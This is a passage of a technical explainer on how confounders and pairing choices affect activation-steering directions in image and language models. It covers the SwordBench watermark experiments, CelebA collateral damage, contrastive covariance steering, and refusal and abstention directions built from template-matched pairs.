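So δ is the concept's vector u plus, for every other feature, that feature's vector times the gap in its frequency. Parity makes every gap zero, even for features nobody thought to check, so δ equals u.

Suppose a topic appears in 70% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones. Suppose also that its vector is perpendicular to the concept's vector and three times as long. The gap between the two percentages is 0.4, so the error term is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 times as long as the concept's vector. The cosine similarity between δ and u is 1/√(1 + 1.2²), which is about 0.64, so the angle between them is about 50 degrees. The table shows other gaps for the same topic.

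| Topic among positives / negatives | Gap | Length of error relative to u | Cosine between δ and u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 55% / 45% | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.96 |
| 60% / 40% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 70% / 30% | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 100% / 0% | 1 | 3 | 0.32 |

Adding δ at 70/30 still moves an activation by the full concept vector, but it also adds 0.4 of the topic. Orthogonalisation fares worse. Two inputs that differ only in the concept remain 77% as far apart as before. And because the direction is mostly topic, removing it from a text on that topic pushes the text backwards along the concept, by about 1.5 times the concept's length. (When Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, skewed the topics of their examples on purpose, the uncorrected direction did turn towards the topic.)

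Small gaps also add up. Ten perpendicular features of this size, each split 55/45, lower the cosine to 0.73. With 50 unpaired examples per class, chance alone typically produces a gap this large (about 0.1) in a feature that half of all inputs have. Exact pairs remove this sampling error at any sample size, and Zaigrajew and colleagues found that paired sets needed fewer images to give a stable direction.

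The assumption that the topic is perpendicular to the concept has some support. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) explains that theory predicts roughly perpendicular directions for causally separable concepts, which are concepts that can each be changed without affecting the other. Earlier experiments, summarised in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found this for concepts such as gender and English-to-French translation. But the prediction holds under a specially chosen inner product, not necessarily the ordinary dot product. If the two vectors aren't perpendicular under the dot product, the formula for δ still holds, and only the angle changes.

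### Imbalance in natural data

Real datasets can have gaps much larger than 0.4. By Zaigrajew and colleagues' counts for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, 99.96% of the people with a moustache are male, against about 39% of those without one. If the negatives are random photographs without a moustache, the "moustache" direction therefore contains about 0.6 of the vector for "male". The size of this contribution depends on the gap rather than on how often the two attributes occur together. Zaigrajew and colleagues list "no beard" as the main confounder of smiling because 88% of smiling people have no beard, but about 79% of everyone else also have no beard, so the gap is only 0.08.

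Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In its training set, 85% of the images with a water background show waterbirds, compared with under 2% of those with a land background. Zaigrajew and colleagues wanted a direction for the background, but random sampling gave them one aligned with the type of bird. They fixed this by comparing images of the same type of bird on both backgrounds. This balances the types of bird across backgrounds without exact pairs, though the training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

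Researchers who have no matched negatives sometimes subtract the mean of the whole dataset instead. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes this heuristic as reducing "the influence of general model biases". It removes the centre m but not the confounders, because the result is a shorter vector in the same direction as δ, as with FastCAV.

Another option is to label the other concepts and correct for them. Zhou and Gerych (2026), in *ConceptBasis*, labelled images for 256 concepts and fitted one regression that predicts the embedding (the model's final activation) from all the labels at once. Each concept's coefficient estimates how the embedding changes when that concept changes and the other labels stay fixed. In the same model, the typical overlap between concept directions (the root-mean-square cosine) fell from 0.171 with class means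 to 0.111 with the regression. Some of the original overlap could have been real, so the drop doesn't prove that the new directions are more accurate. They hardly helped in a test that added up ten directions to find an image with those attributes. The right image was in the top five 57.5% of the time, compared with 57.2% for class means. Making the directions exactly perpendicular afterwards raised this to 65.7%, and training small networks on top of the unchanged model to separate the concepts instead raised it to 72.8%. The regression also can't correct for unlabelled features, and the main advantage of exact pairs is that they can.

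### Re-pairing the same examples

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes contrastive activation addition as the mean of the differences within pairs, and also as a difference-of-means recipe. These are the same calculation. If π is any one-to-one matching of n positive examples to n negative ones, then

(1/n) Σ (h⁺_k − h⁻_π(k)) = μ₊ − μ₋,

because each activation appears in the sum exactly once, whatever its partner. Shuffling the partners changes the individual differences but not their average. Indeed, *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) points out that the difference of means needs no pairs and works with classes of different sizes. Good pairs help this method only because they balance the classes.

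LAT and directional agreement do depend on the partners. Take four activations whose first number records the concept and whose second records the topic.

| | Without the topic | With the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | (0, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Positive | (1, 0) | (1, 3) |

Pairing examples within each topic gives two differences of (1, 0). The difference of means is (1, 0), LAT returns the same direction if it does not subtract the mean from the differences, and directional agreement is 1. Pairing across topics gives differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their average is still (1, 0), but directional agreement falls to 0.32 and LAT returns (0, 1), the topic direction, with no concept component.

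Pairing across topics every time is the worst case. With random partners, half the pairs match in topic, and the concept narrowly remains the largest component. After rescaling, it accounts for 55% of the differences' squared length and the topic for 45%. But if we add a second feature that behaves like the topic and is independent of it, the concept's share falls to 31% and the two other features have 34% each, so LAT loses the concept entirely. Zaigrajew and colleagues observed a collapse of this kind when they broke up LAT's pairs, while the difference of means barely changed.

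In the multiple-choice questions that Panickssery and colleagues used, the two halves of each pair differ in the answer letter as well as the behaviour, so they violate parity. If the answer that matches the behaviour is A in half the questions and B in the other half, the effect of the letter cancels out in δ. But the letter still affects each pair's difference, which lowers directional agreement. Low agreement can therefore mean either that the concept has no consistent direction or that the pairs differ in something besides the concept.

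Directional agreement can also be too high, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with. Even 30 mutually perpendicular differences of equal length would score 1/√30, or about 0.18. Sonthalia and colleagues avoid this by comparing each difference with the average of the others, which gives 0 in that case.

### What exact pairs do not guarantee

Under parity, δ is the average effect of the concept on the example inputs. That average is a good steering direction only if the effect is similar across inputs. The earlier two-input table, with changes of (1, 4) and (1, −4), satisfied parity, but its difference of means, (1, 0), matched neither change. If the concept always moves activations in the same direction but by different amounts, δ points the right way but is too long for some inputs and too short for others.

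The average also depends on the mix of examples. Suppose a concept has one effect in conversation and a perpendicular effect of equal size in computer code, and 90% of the pairs are conversations. The cosine between δ and the conversation effect is then 0.99, but the cosine between δ and the code effect is only 0.11. The direction is nearly useless for code, even though every pair differs only in the concept. Sonthalia and colleagues found that many directions don't carry over between settings, which suggests that effects do vary in this way.

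A pair can also change two things at once. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that one pair of words can correspond to several concepts, and that a concept such as truthfulness has no obvious pair of words. Going from "king" to "queen", for instance, changes the gender and may also change who rules the country. According to ojorgensen, "Love" minus "Hate" adds love and subtracts hate, which are two separate features unless the model represents them as exact opposites. Adding more pairs of the same kind doesn't remove the extra feature, because it has a gap of 1 in all of them.

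*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) found that a difference-of-means vector for unsafe content also contained directions for rejection, and that removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. Xenos and colleagues warn that style, format and response length can differ systematically within pairs, and that hidden imbalances can remain after deliberate balancing. It isn't always clear which of these differences count as errors. If politeness takes more words, for example, a pair of answers of equal length might be less natural than a pair of unequal length.

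Photographs rarely come in exact pairs, such as the same kitchen clean and dirty, from the same angle and in the same light. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore use only images they watermarked or corrupted themselves to measure how completely steering removes a concept. Sonthalia and colleagues argue that text avoids the problem because it leaves out details such as stroke width. That is true of single words, but longer texts can also differ in tone and length.

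### Approximate pairs by optimal assignment

Sonthalia and colleagues build approximate pairs within each setting. They take n images with one value of the concept (say, two fingers) and n with the other (three fingers), and choose the one-to-one matching π that minimises the total distance between partners' embeddings:

Σ ‖e_k − e′_π(k)‖.

This is the linear sum assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly without trying every matching. The solution uses every image exactly once, which pairing each image with its nearest neighbour does not guarantee.

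The method works perfectly when every image has an exact counterpart in the other set and the concept always adds the same vector. By the re-pairing argument, the differences add up to nδ however the images are paired. The lengths of several vectors can't add up to less than the length of their sum, so no matching has a total distance below n‖δ‖. The true pairs reach this minimum because each pair differs by exactly δ. In the four-activation example, the true pairs have a total distance of 2 and the swapped pairs have 6.3.

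Without exact counterparts, the method relies on distance reflecting similarity in the other concepts, an assumption that Sonthalia and colleagues state. But distance mostly reflects whatever the network encodes most strongly. Two kitchens might be close because they match in layout and lighting, yet differ in something the network encodes less strongly that still affects the output.

The matching also raises the directional agreement it is used to measure. If the average agreement weights each difference by its length, the total distance equals n‖δ‖ divided by that agreement, so minimising the distance maximises the agreement. Sonthalia and colleagues used random pairs as the chance baseline for their matched pairs, so part of the margin over chance may come from the matching itself.

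Matching all the examples one-to-one doesn't correct an imbalance either, because it leaves δ unchanged. With 100 examples per class and the 70/30 topic, 30 pairs can have the topic in both examples and 30 can have it in neither. The remaining 40 pairs must each combine a positive example on the topic with a negative one off it, which reintroduces the full error of 0.4 times the topic's vector. Discarding those 40 pairs restores the balance but loses 40% of the data. Reusing the 30 on-topic negatives as partners for all 70 on-topic positives keeps every positive example, but makes the estimate depend heavily on a few negatives.

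## Controlled image experiments with exact pairs

Exact pairs are rare among photographs, but researchers can make them by editing images. For SwordBench, their May 2026 benchmark, Zaigrajew and colleagues printed a misleading word across a photograph and recorded how many more mistakes a classifier made. They then removed the word's direction from the activation and counted how many of the mistakes disappeared. They also tried the removal methods on ordinary photographs, which have no exact counterparts, and some of the methods that had corrected the most mistakes caused by the printed words did the most harm.

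Printing "husky" across an image of a cat doesn't change the correct label, so steering can be scored by counting correct answers. Tests on text are less clear because adding a word to a sentence shifts every later token and can change what the sentence means, and someone then has to judge whether the steered answer is any better.

### How the benchmark works

SwordBench uses three encoders, networks that turn an image into an activation, here the 768 numbers from the final layer. OpenAI's CLIP and Google's SigLIP learned by matching images to captions, while Meta's DINOv2 learned from images alone. Zaigrajew and colleagues left the encoders' weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on the activations, either linear or with a hidden layer. Steering changes the activation before it reaches the classifier.

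This makes the results easy to interpret, but it limits them to one layer with almost nothing after it. Researchers usually steer language models at a middle layer, so many later layers process the altered activation. SwordBench can't detect failures that arise in those later layers.

It also tests only removal, by orthogonalisation. Adding a direction requires choosing a steering strength, and the best strength might differ between measures, which would make comparisons between methods hard to interpret. For similar reasons, Zaigrajew and colleagues left out methods that repeat the removal for some number of rounds, as well as LEACE, which needs a covariance matrix and therefore far more examples than they had.

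The comparison covered 16 methods, but only 13 were distinct. FastCAV and the pattern method gave the same direction as the difference of means, as expected from the algebra, and one of the sparse-autoencoder versions was also a duplicate. A few methods had two variants, and the published tables show whichever did better overall, which makes those methods look slightly better than they are.

The watermark test uses ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with 50 test images per class. A watermark is the name of a class in semi-transparent letters. While training the classifier, Zaigrajew and colleagues printed each image's own class name on it, so the classifier learned to trust the words. In the test they printed the wrong name. They chose two combinations that did a lot of damage:

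| | Accuracy lost with CLIP | With SigLIP | With DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "husky" on cats | 42 points | 16 points | 0 |
| "church" on goldfish | 24 points | 12 points | 0 |

DINOv2 was immune, perhaps because it never learned from captions, so it drops out of this part of the benchmark.

### Four measures

Steering disparity is the share of the lost accuracy that stays lost after the removal:

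(clean accuracy − accuracy after removal) / (clean accuracy − watermarked accuracy).

If a classifier gets 90% of clean images right, 60% of watermarked ones, and 78% of watermarked ones after the removal, the disparity is (90 − 78)/(90 − 60) = 0.4. A value of 0 means full recovery and 1 means none. A value above 1 means the removal lowered accuracy on watermarked images even further.

Collateral damage is the accuracy lost on images that never contained the concept. Unlike disparity, it can be measured without exact pairs, so it also works for ordinary photographs.

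The other two measures compare the directions for different concepts. Maximum similarity is the highest cosine similarity between a concept's direction and any other concept's direction in the same dataset. Cross-concept robustness measures how well a direction still detects its own concept after another concept is removed. It is the AUC after the removal divided by the AUC before, for the removal that lowers the AUC most. If removing high cheekbones lowered the AUC for smiling from 0.90 to 0.72, and no other removal lowered it further, the robustness would be 0.8.

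A useless detector scores well on robustness because it has no performance to lose. On one dataset, LAT's direction for a land background had a robustness of 1.00 with DINOv2, even though its AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

### Removing a watermark

The table gives results, averaged over five runs, for directions that Zaigrajew and colleagues computed from 500 exact pairs drawn from all ten classes. Each cell lists F1, then the disparity. F1 measures how well the direction detects the watermark. It combines the share of flagged images that have a watermark with the share of watermarked images that the direction flags, and a perfect score is 1.

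| Method | SigLIP, husky on cat | SigLIP, church on goldfish | CLIP, husky on cat | CLIP, church on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.89 / 0.39 | 0.97 / 0.69 | 0.91 / 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.43 |
| Logistic regression | 0.88 / 0.49 | 0.96 / 0.66 | 0.94 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.32 |
| Difference of means | 0.88 / 0.11 | 0.77 / 0.19 | 0.88 / 0.40 | 0.94 / 0.17 |
| AurA | 0.95 / 0.11 | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.92 / 0.23 | 0.96 / 0.08 |
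| LAT | 0.51 / 0.04 | 0.54 / 0.15 | 0.50 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.00 |
| PCA | 0.46 / 3.6 | 0.20 / 2.6 | 0.69 / 0.18 | 0.94 / 0.13 |

LAT restores the most accuracy in every column, even though it is always among the worst detectors. The support vector machine detects the watermark well each time but leaves 39% to 83% of the damage. On cats with SigLIP, the support vector machine and the difference of means detect the watermark almost equally well (0.89 and 0.88), but their disparities are 0.39 and 0.11, respectively.

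The SigLIP results rest on very few images. A 16-point loss on cats is eight images out of 50, so each image changes the disparity by about 0.12. The gap between LAT (0.04) and the difference of means (0.11) is therefore negligible, at about half an image per run. LAT and the support vector machine differ by about three cat images. On goldfish, SigLIP lost only six images to begin with. CLIP gives better evidence because it lost 21 cat images and 12 goldfish images. LAT returned accuracy to its clean level in every run, whereas the difference of means left a deficit of about eight cat images and two goldfish images.

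LAT's F1 also makes it look like a worse detector than it is. F1 depends on a cut-off, which Zaigrajew and colleagues set on the training images. On cats with SigLIP, LAT's AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was 0.81, still clearly below the 0.98 for the difference of means and 0.99 for the support vector machine.

Why would a good detector repair so little? Suppose the classifier is linear, and let r be its weight vector for "cat" minus its weight vector for "husky". It prefers "cat" to "husky" when r·h is high enough. Orthogonalisation against a direction v of length 1 changes r·h by

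−(v·h)(r·v).

If v is perpendicular to r, the change is zero, so the classifier's choice between cat and husky stays the same however well v detects the watermark. A support vector machine picks v for detection alone, so it can use any reliable trace of lettering, including those that do not affect the classifier's choice. This agrees with the earlier two-dimensional example, in which orthogonalising against the best detector left two-thirds of the difference between the classes.

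Collateral damage on these images was close to zero for nearly every method except PCA, which caused about nine points of damage to SigLIP in both tests. This is probably because SigLIP's activations across ten classes vary most with the object in the picture, so PCA removed that variation. When Zaigrajew and colleagues used only goldfish images, PCA found the "church" watermark easily (AUC 0.98) and reduced the disparity from 2.6 to 0.15.

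### Pairs within a class, across classes, and none

To test how much the pairing matters, Zaigrajew and colleagues computed each direction from three kinds of training set. The first contained exact pairs from the affected class only (cats or goldfish), the second contained exact pairs from all ten classes, and the third also covered all ten classes but used different images for the watermarked and clean examples. The cells below give the disparity for these three sets, in that order.

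| | LAT | Difference of means | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, husky on cat | 0.01 / 0.04 / 3.1 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.16 / 0.39 / 0.29 |
| SigLIP, church on goldfish | 0.42 / 0.15 / 2.2 | 0.15 / 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.49 / 0.69 / 0.69 |
| CLIP, husky on cat | 0.06 / 0.00 / 1.3 | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.36 | 0.57 / 0.83 / 0.63 |
| CLIP, church on goldfish | 0.20 / 0.00 / 3.6 | 0.08 / 0.17 / 0.15 | 0.08 / 0.43 / 0.35 |

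Without exact pairs, removing LAT's direction leaves accuracy about 86 points below its clean level (a disparity of 3.6 on a 24-point loss). The differences between unrelated images come mostly from the objects in them, so removing the direction takes away information the classifier needs.

The difference of means is nearly the same for paired and unpaired images from all ten classes, since 500 random images on each side are roughly balanced even without pairing.

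LAT can do poorly even with exact pairs. The goldfish-only set has perfect parity, but on both encoders LAT did worse with it than with pairs from all ten classes. With CLIP, its AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.55. LAT's need for parity explains the unpaired results, but it can't explain this drop.

The support vector machine showed the opposite pattern, doing better with images of the affected class alone in all four tests, possibly because those images resemble the ones it was then used to repair. Exact pairs gave it no visible benefit over unpaired images when both came from all ten classes. If anything, it did slightly worse with exact pairs, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

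### Does LAT throw away the shared shift?

LAT's odd combination of weak detection and strong repair might come from the version of PCA that Im and Li objected to. If LAT subtracts the mean of the pair differences, it removes the shift that all watermarked images share and keeps only how the watermark's effect varies from image to image.

Some researchers avoid this by reversing the sign of about half the differences. Zou and colleagues reversed every other difference in part of their work, and *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* chooses the signs at random.

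The usual code subtracts the mean. For example, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers*, from panda-guard's library of defences for language models, subtracts the mean explicitly and then calls a standard PCA routine that subtracts it again. The developers adapted this code from Zou and colleagues' repository. The labels record which member of each pair is positive, so the order within pairs can vary, but the PCA code doesn't check that the order varies. Whether LAT keeps the shared shift therefore depends on how the user prepared the pairs.

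*Two bugs in repeng*, a bug report by bamdad on a different steering library, describes a severe case of this problem. bamdad compared one fixed positive prompt with many negative ones. At every layer, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the first principal component of the negative examples alone, so it had practically nothing to do with the concept. Directions computed from two halves of the data agreed only weakly (about 0.1 to 0.4), while difference-of-means directions from the two halves agreed at about 0.98. The report covers only this unusual design.

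SwordBench's results suggest that its LAT also lost the shared shift. In the goldfish-only test with CLIP, plain PCA detected the "church" watermark perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, so the watermark was apparently the largest source of variation among those images. Subtracting each image's clean partner cancels the goldfish and should make the watermark stand out even more, yet LAT scored 0.55 using the same pairs. LAT would almost certainly have found the shared shift if it had still been there. Similarly, plain PCA detected image noise perfectly on SigLIP, while LAT was close to guessing. The PCA figures may come from the variant that uses only positive examples, which would make the comparison less direct and weaken this inference.

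A made-up example shows how such a LAT could still repair the damage. Suppose three watermarks shift the activations of three images by (3, 0), (3, 1) and (3, 2). The first number shows whether lettering is present, and the classifier uses only the second. The average shift is (3, 1). After subtracting it, only the second number varies, so LAT (without its rescaling step) returns (0, 1). This direction is a poor detector because the first watermark doesn't change the activations along it. But orthogonalising against it removes everything the classifier uses. Orthogonalising against the difference of means leaves errors of −0.9, 0 and 0.9 in the second number.

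The example is too simple in one respect. Removing the second number would also hurt performance on clean images, but LAT with exact pairs did not hurt performance on SwordBench's clean images. The real classifiers presumably had enough other evidence to compensate.

If this account is right, LAT's success wouldn't carry over to addition, because adding (0, 1) to a clean image would reproduce the part of a watermark that varies but not the part that all watermarks share.

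### The reversal on ordinary photographs

For natural data, Zaigrajew and colleagues relied mainly on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. The classifier labeled each face as male or not. They removed 39 other attributes, such as eyeglasses or a pointy nose, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy the classifier lost on faces without that attribute. A perfect method would cause no loss. The table gives the average loss in percentage points.

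| Method | DINOv2 | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Logistic regression | 0.35 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| AurA | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| LAT | 2.8 | 33.9 | 25.1 |
| PCA | 8.3 | 49.5 | 32.9 |
| Difference of means | 15.3 | 17.6 | 11.3 |

The difference of means repaired watermarks better than the support vector machine in all four tests, but here it does far more damage. Correlated attributes are the likely reason. In SwordBench's counts for the CelebA training set, 79% of the people with eyeglasses are male, compared with about 39% of those without. By the earlier formula for concepts that add, the difference of means for eyeglasses contains 0.4 times the vector for "male". Zaigrajew and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but this doesn't balance the sexes within each group. More data wouldn't help, since the direction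 hardly changes after about 300 images.

If the image representation encodes the glasses, a support vector machine can detect them without using sex. Its directions for different attributes are also much more distinct than those from the difference of means. With DINOv2, the average maximum similarity was 0.17 for the support vector machine and 0.82 for the difference of means (angles of about 80 and 35 degrees). Cross-concept robustness was 0.97 and 0.82, respectively. These figures are only indirect evidence for the explanation, because Zaigrajew and colleagues left "male" out of the concepts they compared.

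The expression −(v·h)(r·v) explains both parts of the reversal. On a watermarked image, removing v has to change the classifier's answer, so v must overlap with r. On a face without the attribute, removing v should leave the answer unchanged, so any overlap between v and the classifier's weights for "male" can only do harm. The support vector machine's directions seem to overlap little with the classifier's weights in either case, which would explain why removing them repairs less on watermarked images and does less harm on faces.

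A low score for collateral damage is weak evidence that a removal worked, because a direction with no effect on the classifier would score a perfect zero. With DINOv2, one sparse-autoencoder version of AurA had collateral damage of 0.01 points, even though its maximum similarity was 1.00, so the direction for each attribute was practically identical to the direction for some other attribute. CelebA has no exact pairs, so nobody can calculate a disparity for it to check whether the support vector machine removed anything that mattered.

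Part of the damage may also come from orthogonalisation setting the value along v to zero, which may be far from the average. Suppose men average 5 along v, women average 3, and the classifier separates them at 4. After the removal everyone is at 0, so the classifier labels every face female. PCA's loss of 49.5 points with CLIP leaves an accuracy of about 50% at best, which looks more like such a shift than a loss of detail. Setting the value to its average instead would avoid the shift without requiring a covariance matrix.

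Accuracy on a single task can miss other side effects. Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026) warn in *Wring Out the Bias* that projecting a concept out of the activations of CLIP and similar models can remove the targeted bias while amplifying biased shortcuts involving concepts nobody considered. SwordBench's collateral damage measure would detect such a shortcut only if it affected the one classification task.

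### Three other natural datasets

ISIC is a collection of skin-lesion photographs in which irrelevant objects correlate with the diagnosis. Rulers appear next to 81% of malignant lesions and 31% of benign ones in the training set, but 8% and 86% in the test set. The difference of means again caused more collateral damage than the support vector machine with DINOv2 (9.0 points against 1.6) and SigLIP (7.7 against 1.7), but the two were about equal with CLIP (4.4 and 4.1). Only four concepts had enough examples, so the uncertainty is often as large as the averages. Zaigrajew and colleagues report collateral damage as an absolute value, at least for DINOv2, so if removing the rulers made the classifier more accurate, the table would show the improvement as damage.

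Waterbirds better tests whether correlated concepts explain the damage on CelebA, because matching by type of bird kept the type out of the difference of means. If they do, the difference of means should lose most of its disadvantage on Waterbirds, and it did. Removing its land direction caused a loss of 3.4 points with CLIP and 6.7 with SigLIP, compared with 5.6 and 11.6 for the support vector machine's direction. With DINOv2, the support vector machine still did better, losing 2.6 points compared with 4.5. Zaigrajew and colleagues rate the dataset as low quality and keep it out of their main results because it has only two concepts, whose directions are nearly opposite.

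The last dataset, Counteranimal, has training photographs of animals in their usual surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and test photographs of the same species in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. Here Zaigrajew and colleagues removed all the background directions and then retrained the classifier, which lets it adjust to the altered activations. With CLIP, the difference of means raised accuracy on the unusual backgrounds by 1.4 points, the support vector machine by 1.9 and AurA by 2.4, while LAT lowered it by 1.8. The support vector machine had detected the backgrounds perfectly (AUC 1.0) and AurA slightly less well (0.97). Each animal in the training set appears against only one kind of background, so no one could match the images by animal, as was done in Waterbirds, and the methods probably also removed some information about the animals.

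## Experiments that unbalance or corrupt the training examples

Natural datasets such as CelebA are unbalanced in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much harm any one imbalance does. Studies of language models have measured the harm from individual changes by starting with examples that work, changing them by a known amount and recomputing the direction. Some changes turn the direction away from the concept, while others only shorten it, which is much easier to repair.

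### Topic skew

Xenos and colleagues tested ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates each steered answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contains the concept, fits the instruction, and is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers sorted the examples into five topics by clustering their activations, then built two sets of equal size. One kept the natural mix of topics, and the other took about 90% of its examples from a single topic.

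Their starting point was a variant of the difference of means called grand-mean centring. It takes the target concept's mean activation and subtracts the average of all the concepts' means, instead of the mean of one negative class. With the natural mix, this direction scored 0.565. With the skewed examples it scored 0.306, and its cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, which means that the topic component was 1.6 times as long as everything else in the vector combined. (The skew must have been stronger in the target's examples than in the other concepts' examples. By the earlier formula for concepts that add, a topic equally common in all of them would have cancelled.)

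Xenos and colleagues also used the topic labels to remove the topic component from the skewed direction, and the score rose to 0.583. So the skewed direction still contained the concept, and nearly all the drop in score came from the added topic component. The corrected direction scored slightly higher than the direction from the natural mix. That could be chance, or the natural mix may have been slightly imbalanced too.

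### Contrastive covariance steering

In practice nobody knows in advance which topic to remove. Xenos and colleagues' method, contrastive covariance steering, estimates this from the other concepts in the dataset. If examples of many unrelated concepts all vary along some direction, that direction probably reflects topic, style or length. The method has six steps:

1. Compute the mean activation μ_c of each concept c, and average these means to get the grand mean μ_G.
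2. Subtract the grand mean from the target concept's mean: δ_t = μ_t − μ_G.
3. For each concept, compute the scatter matrix S_c, the average of (h − μ_G)(h − μ_G)ᵀ over its examples. For a vector w of length 1, wᵀS_c w is the mean squared distance of the examples from the grand mean along w.
4. Subtract the other concepts' average scatter, multiplied by a weight r, from the target's scatter: A_t = S_t − r · average(S_c).
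5. Find the k eigenvectors of A_t with the largest eigenvalues. These are the perpendicular directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds the weighted scatter of the others.
6. Keep only the part of δ_t that lies in the space these eigenvectors span. If the eigenvectors are the columns of W, the steering direction is v = WWᵀδ_t.

On the skewed examples, this direction scored 0.543 and had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic. Its score was 12% lower than with the natural mix, compared with a 46% drop for the unprojected direction, and it used no topic labels.

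The choice of r matters a great deal. In a made-up example, suppose each activation has one number for the concept and one for the topic. The first number is 1 for the target's examples and 0 for all others. The topic adds 2 to the second number, and it appears in 90% of the target's examples and 20% of the other concepts' examples. With many other concepts, the grand mean is about (0, 0.4), so δ_t is (1, 1.4) and its cosine with the topic is 0.81. But the skew also increases the target's scatter along the topic to 2.32, while the other concepts average 0.64. With r = 1 and one eigenvector, the topic therefore remains in the direction, and the cosine only falls to 0.79. It falls to 0.25 with r = 10 and to 0.08 with r = 30.

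Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept in their main experiments, and their values of r on AxBench ranged from 0 to 300. A fixed setting of k = 32 and r = 1 scored 0.14 to 0.19 lower. Someone who suspects a confounder but can't tune r well may therefore get much less protection than in the skew test.

With unskewed examples, projection also raised the AxBench score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 in three models. This suggests that ordinary example sets contain plenty of incidental variation, although the comparison favours the projected version, which has two extra settings to tune. Asking for the concept in the prompt still scored higher on AxBench. The method also needs labelled examples of other concepts. Five to ten of them gave most of the benefit, and performance was slightly worse with 50 than with 20.

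### Template-matched pairs and separate sources

It may be better to keep confounders out of the examples in the first place. Studies of refusal often take harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another, and the two datasets can also differ in length, phrasing and subject. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) compares this practice with using pairs built from a shared template. It covers three reasons a model might decline to answer: the question is ambiguous, the model lacks the knowledge, or the request is harmful.

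To build each pair, a language model blanked out the key phrase in an existing question and filled the blank with a phrase of the opposite kind. For example, a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* became the same question about a novel that doesn't exist. Automatic checks then discarded about a quarter of the missing-knowledge and harmful-request pairs, but almost none of the ambiguity pairs, probably because those needed only a small edit, such as deleting the year of a film.

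Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs, rescaled it to length 1, and added it to or subtracted it from the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The template-matched directions had a larger effect on how often the model declined than the directions from separate sources. This held for all three reasons and for both addition and subtraction, and the gap was visible even at low steering strengths. Random vectors of the same length had no clear effect.

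All the vectors had the same length, so the gap must come from their directions. Most likely, part of each separate-source vector encoded differences between the datasets, leaving a smaller component for abstention. This is an inference, because Itai and colleagues did not report the angle between the two kinds of vector.

The comparison also favours the template-matched directions, because all the test questions came from the same template procedure. With only 64 examples on each side, chance differences in topic would hurt the separate-source directions more. Adding the template-matched directions also made the model decline more questions it should have answered, so a larger effect is not always what a user wants.

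Templates don't guarantee that harmful and harmless examples differ only in harmfulness, either. In one illustration, a tutorial on picking a lock becomes a tutorial on planning a week's meals, which keeps the sentence frame but changes the subject as well as the harmfulness. If harmful requests are usually about crime and their replacements are usually about household tasks, the direction will include that difference too.

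Some datasets can't be rewritten in this way. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* instead matches each positive activation, token by token, to the negative activation with the highest cosine similarity. Unlike one-to-one matching, this can correct an imbalance, because several positives can share one negative. But the nearest negative may also be the one most similar to the positive in the concept itself, in which case subtracting it would remove some of the signal.

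### Seven prompts for the same behaviour

The way questions are presented can change the direction, even when the questions stay the same. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this on 36 behaviours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They varied three parts of the training prompt: a filled-in answer, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five solved examples that do the same. At least one part is needed to create a contrast, which leaves seven combinations.

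For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between directions from different prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Similarity was lowest between directions from prompts that included the answer and directions from prompts that didn't, which makes sense because the model has just read the answer in one case and is about to produce it in the other. Yet all seven types raised the preference for the target answer on average, and none was clearly the best. All seven were also unreliable, with steering lowering that preference on 29% to 43% of the test questions, depending on the type.

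Two nearly perpendicular vectors can have similar effects if the behaviour depends on a single direction u and both vectors have a component along it. If two vectors of length 1 have equal components along u, nothing else in common, and a cosine of 0.07 with each other, then each has a cosine of √0.07, or about 0.26, with u. Most of each vector would be irrelevant to the behaviour, but both would still push it the right way. The vectors might also work through different mechanisms in the later layers, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

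Braun's later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compares the successes and failures in more detail. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, with correlations often above 0.8. The correlations for individual questions varied much more, and some were negative. The prompt type therefore has little influence on which behaviours can be steered, but it affects which questions go wrong. The thesis concludes that better training prompts probably won't fix unreliable steering. That is plausible for changes of this kind, but the experiment didn't test unbalanced examples, because all seven prompt types used matched pairs on the same questions.

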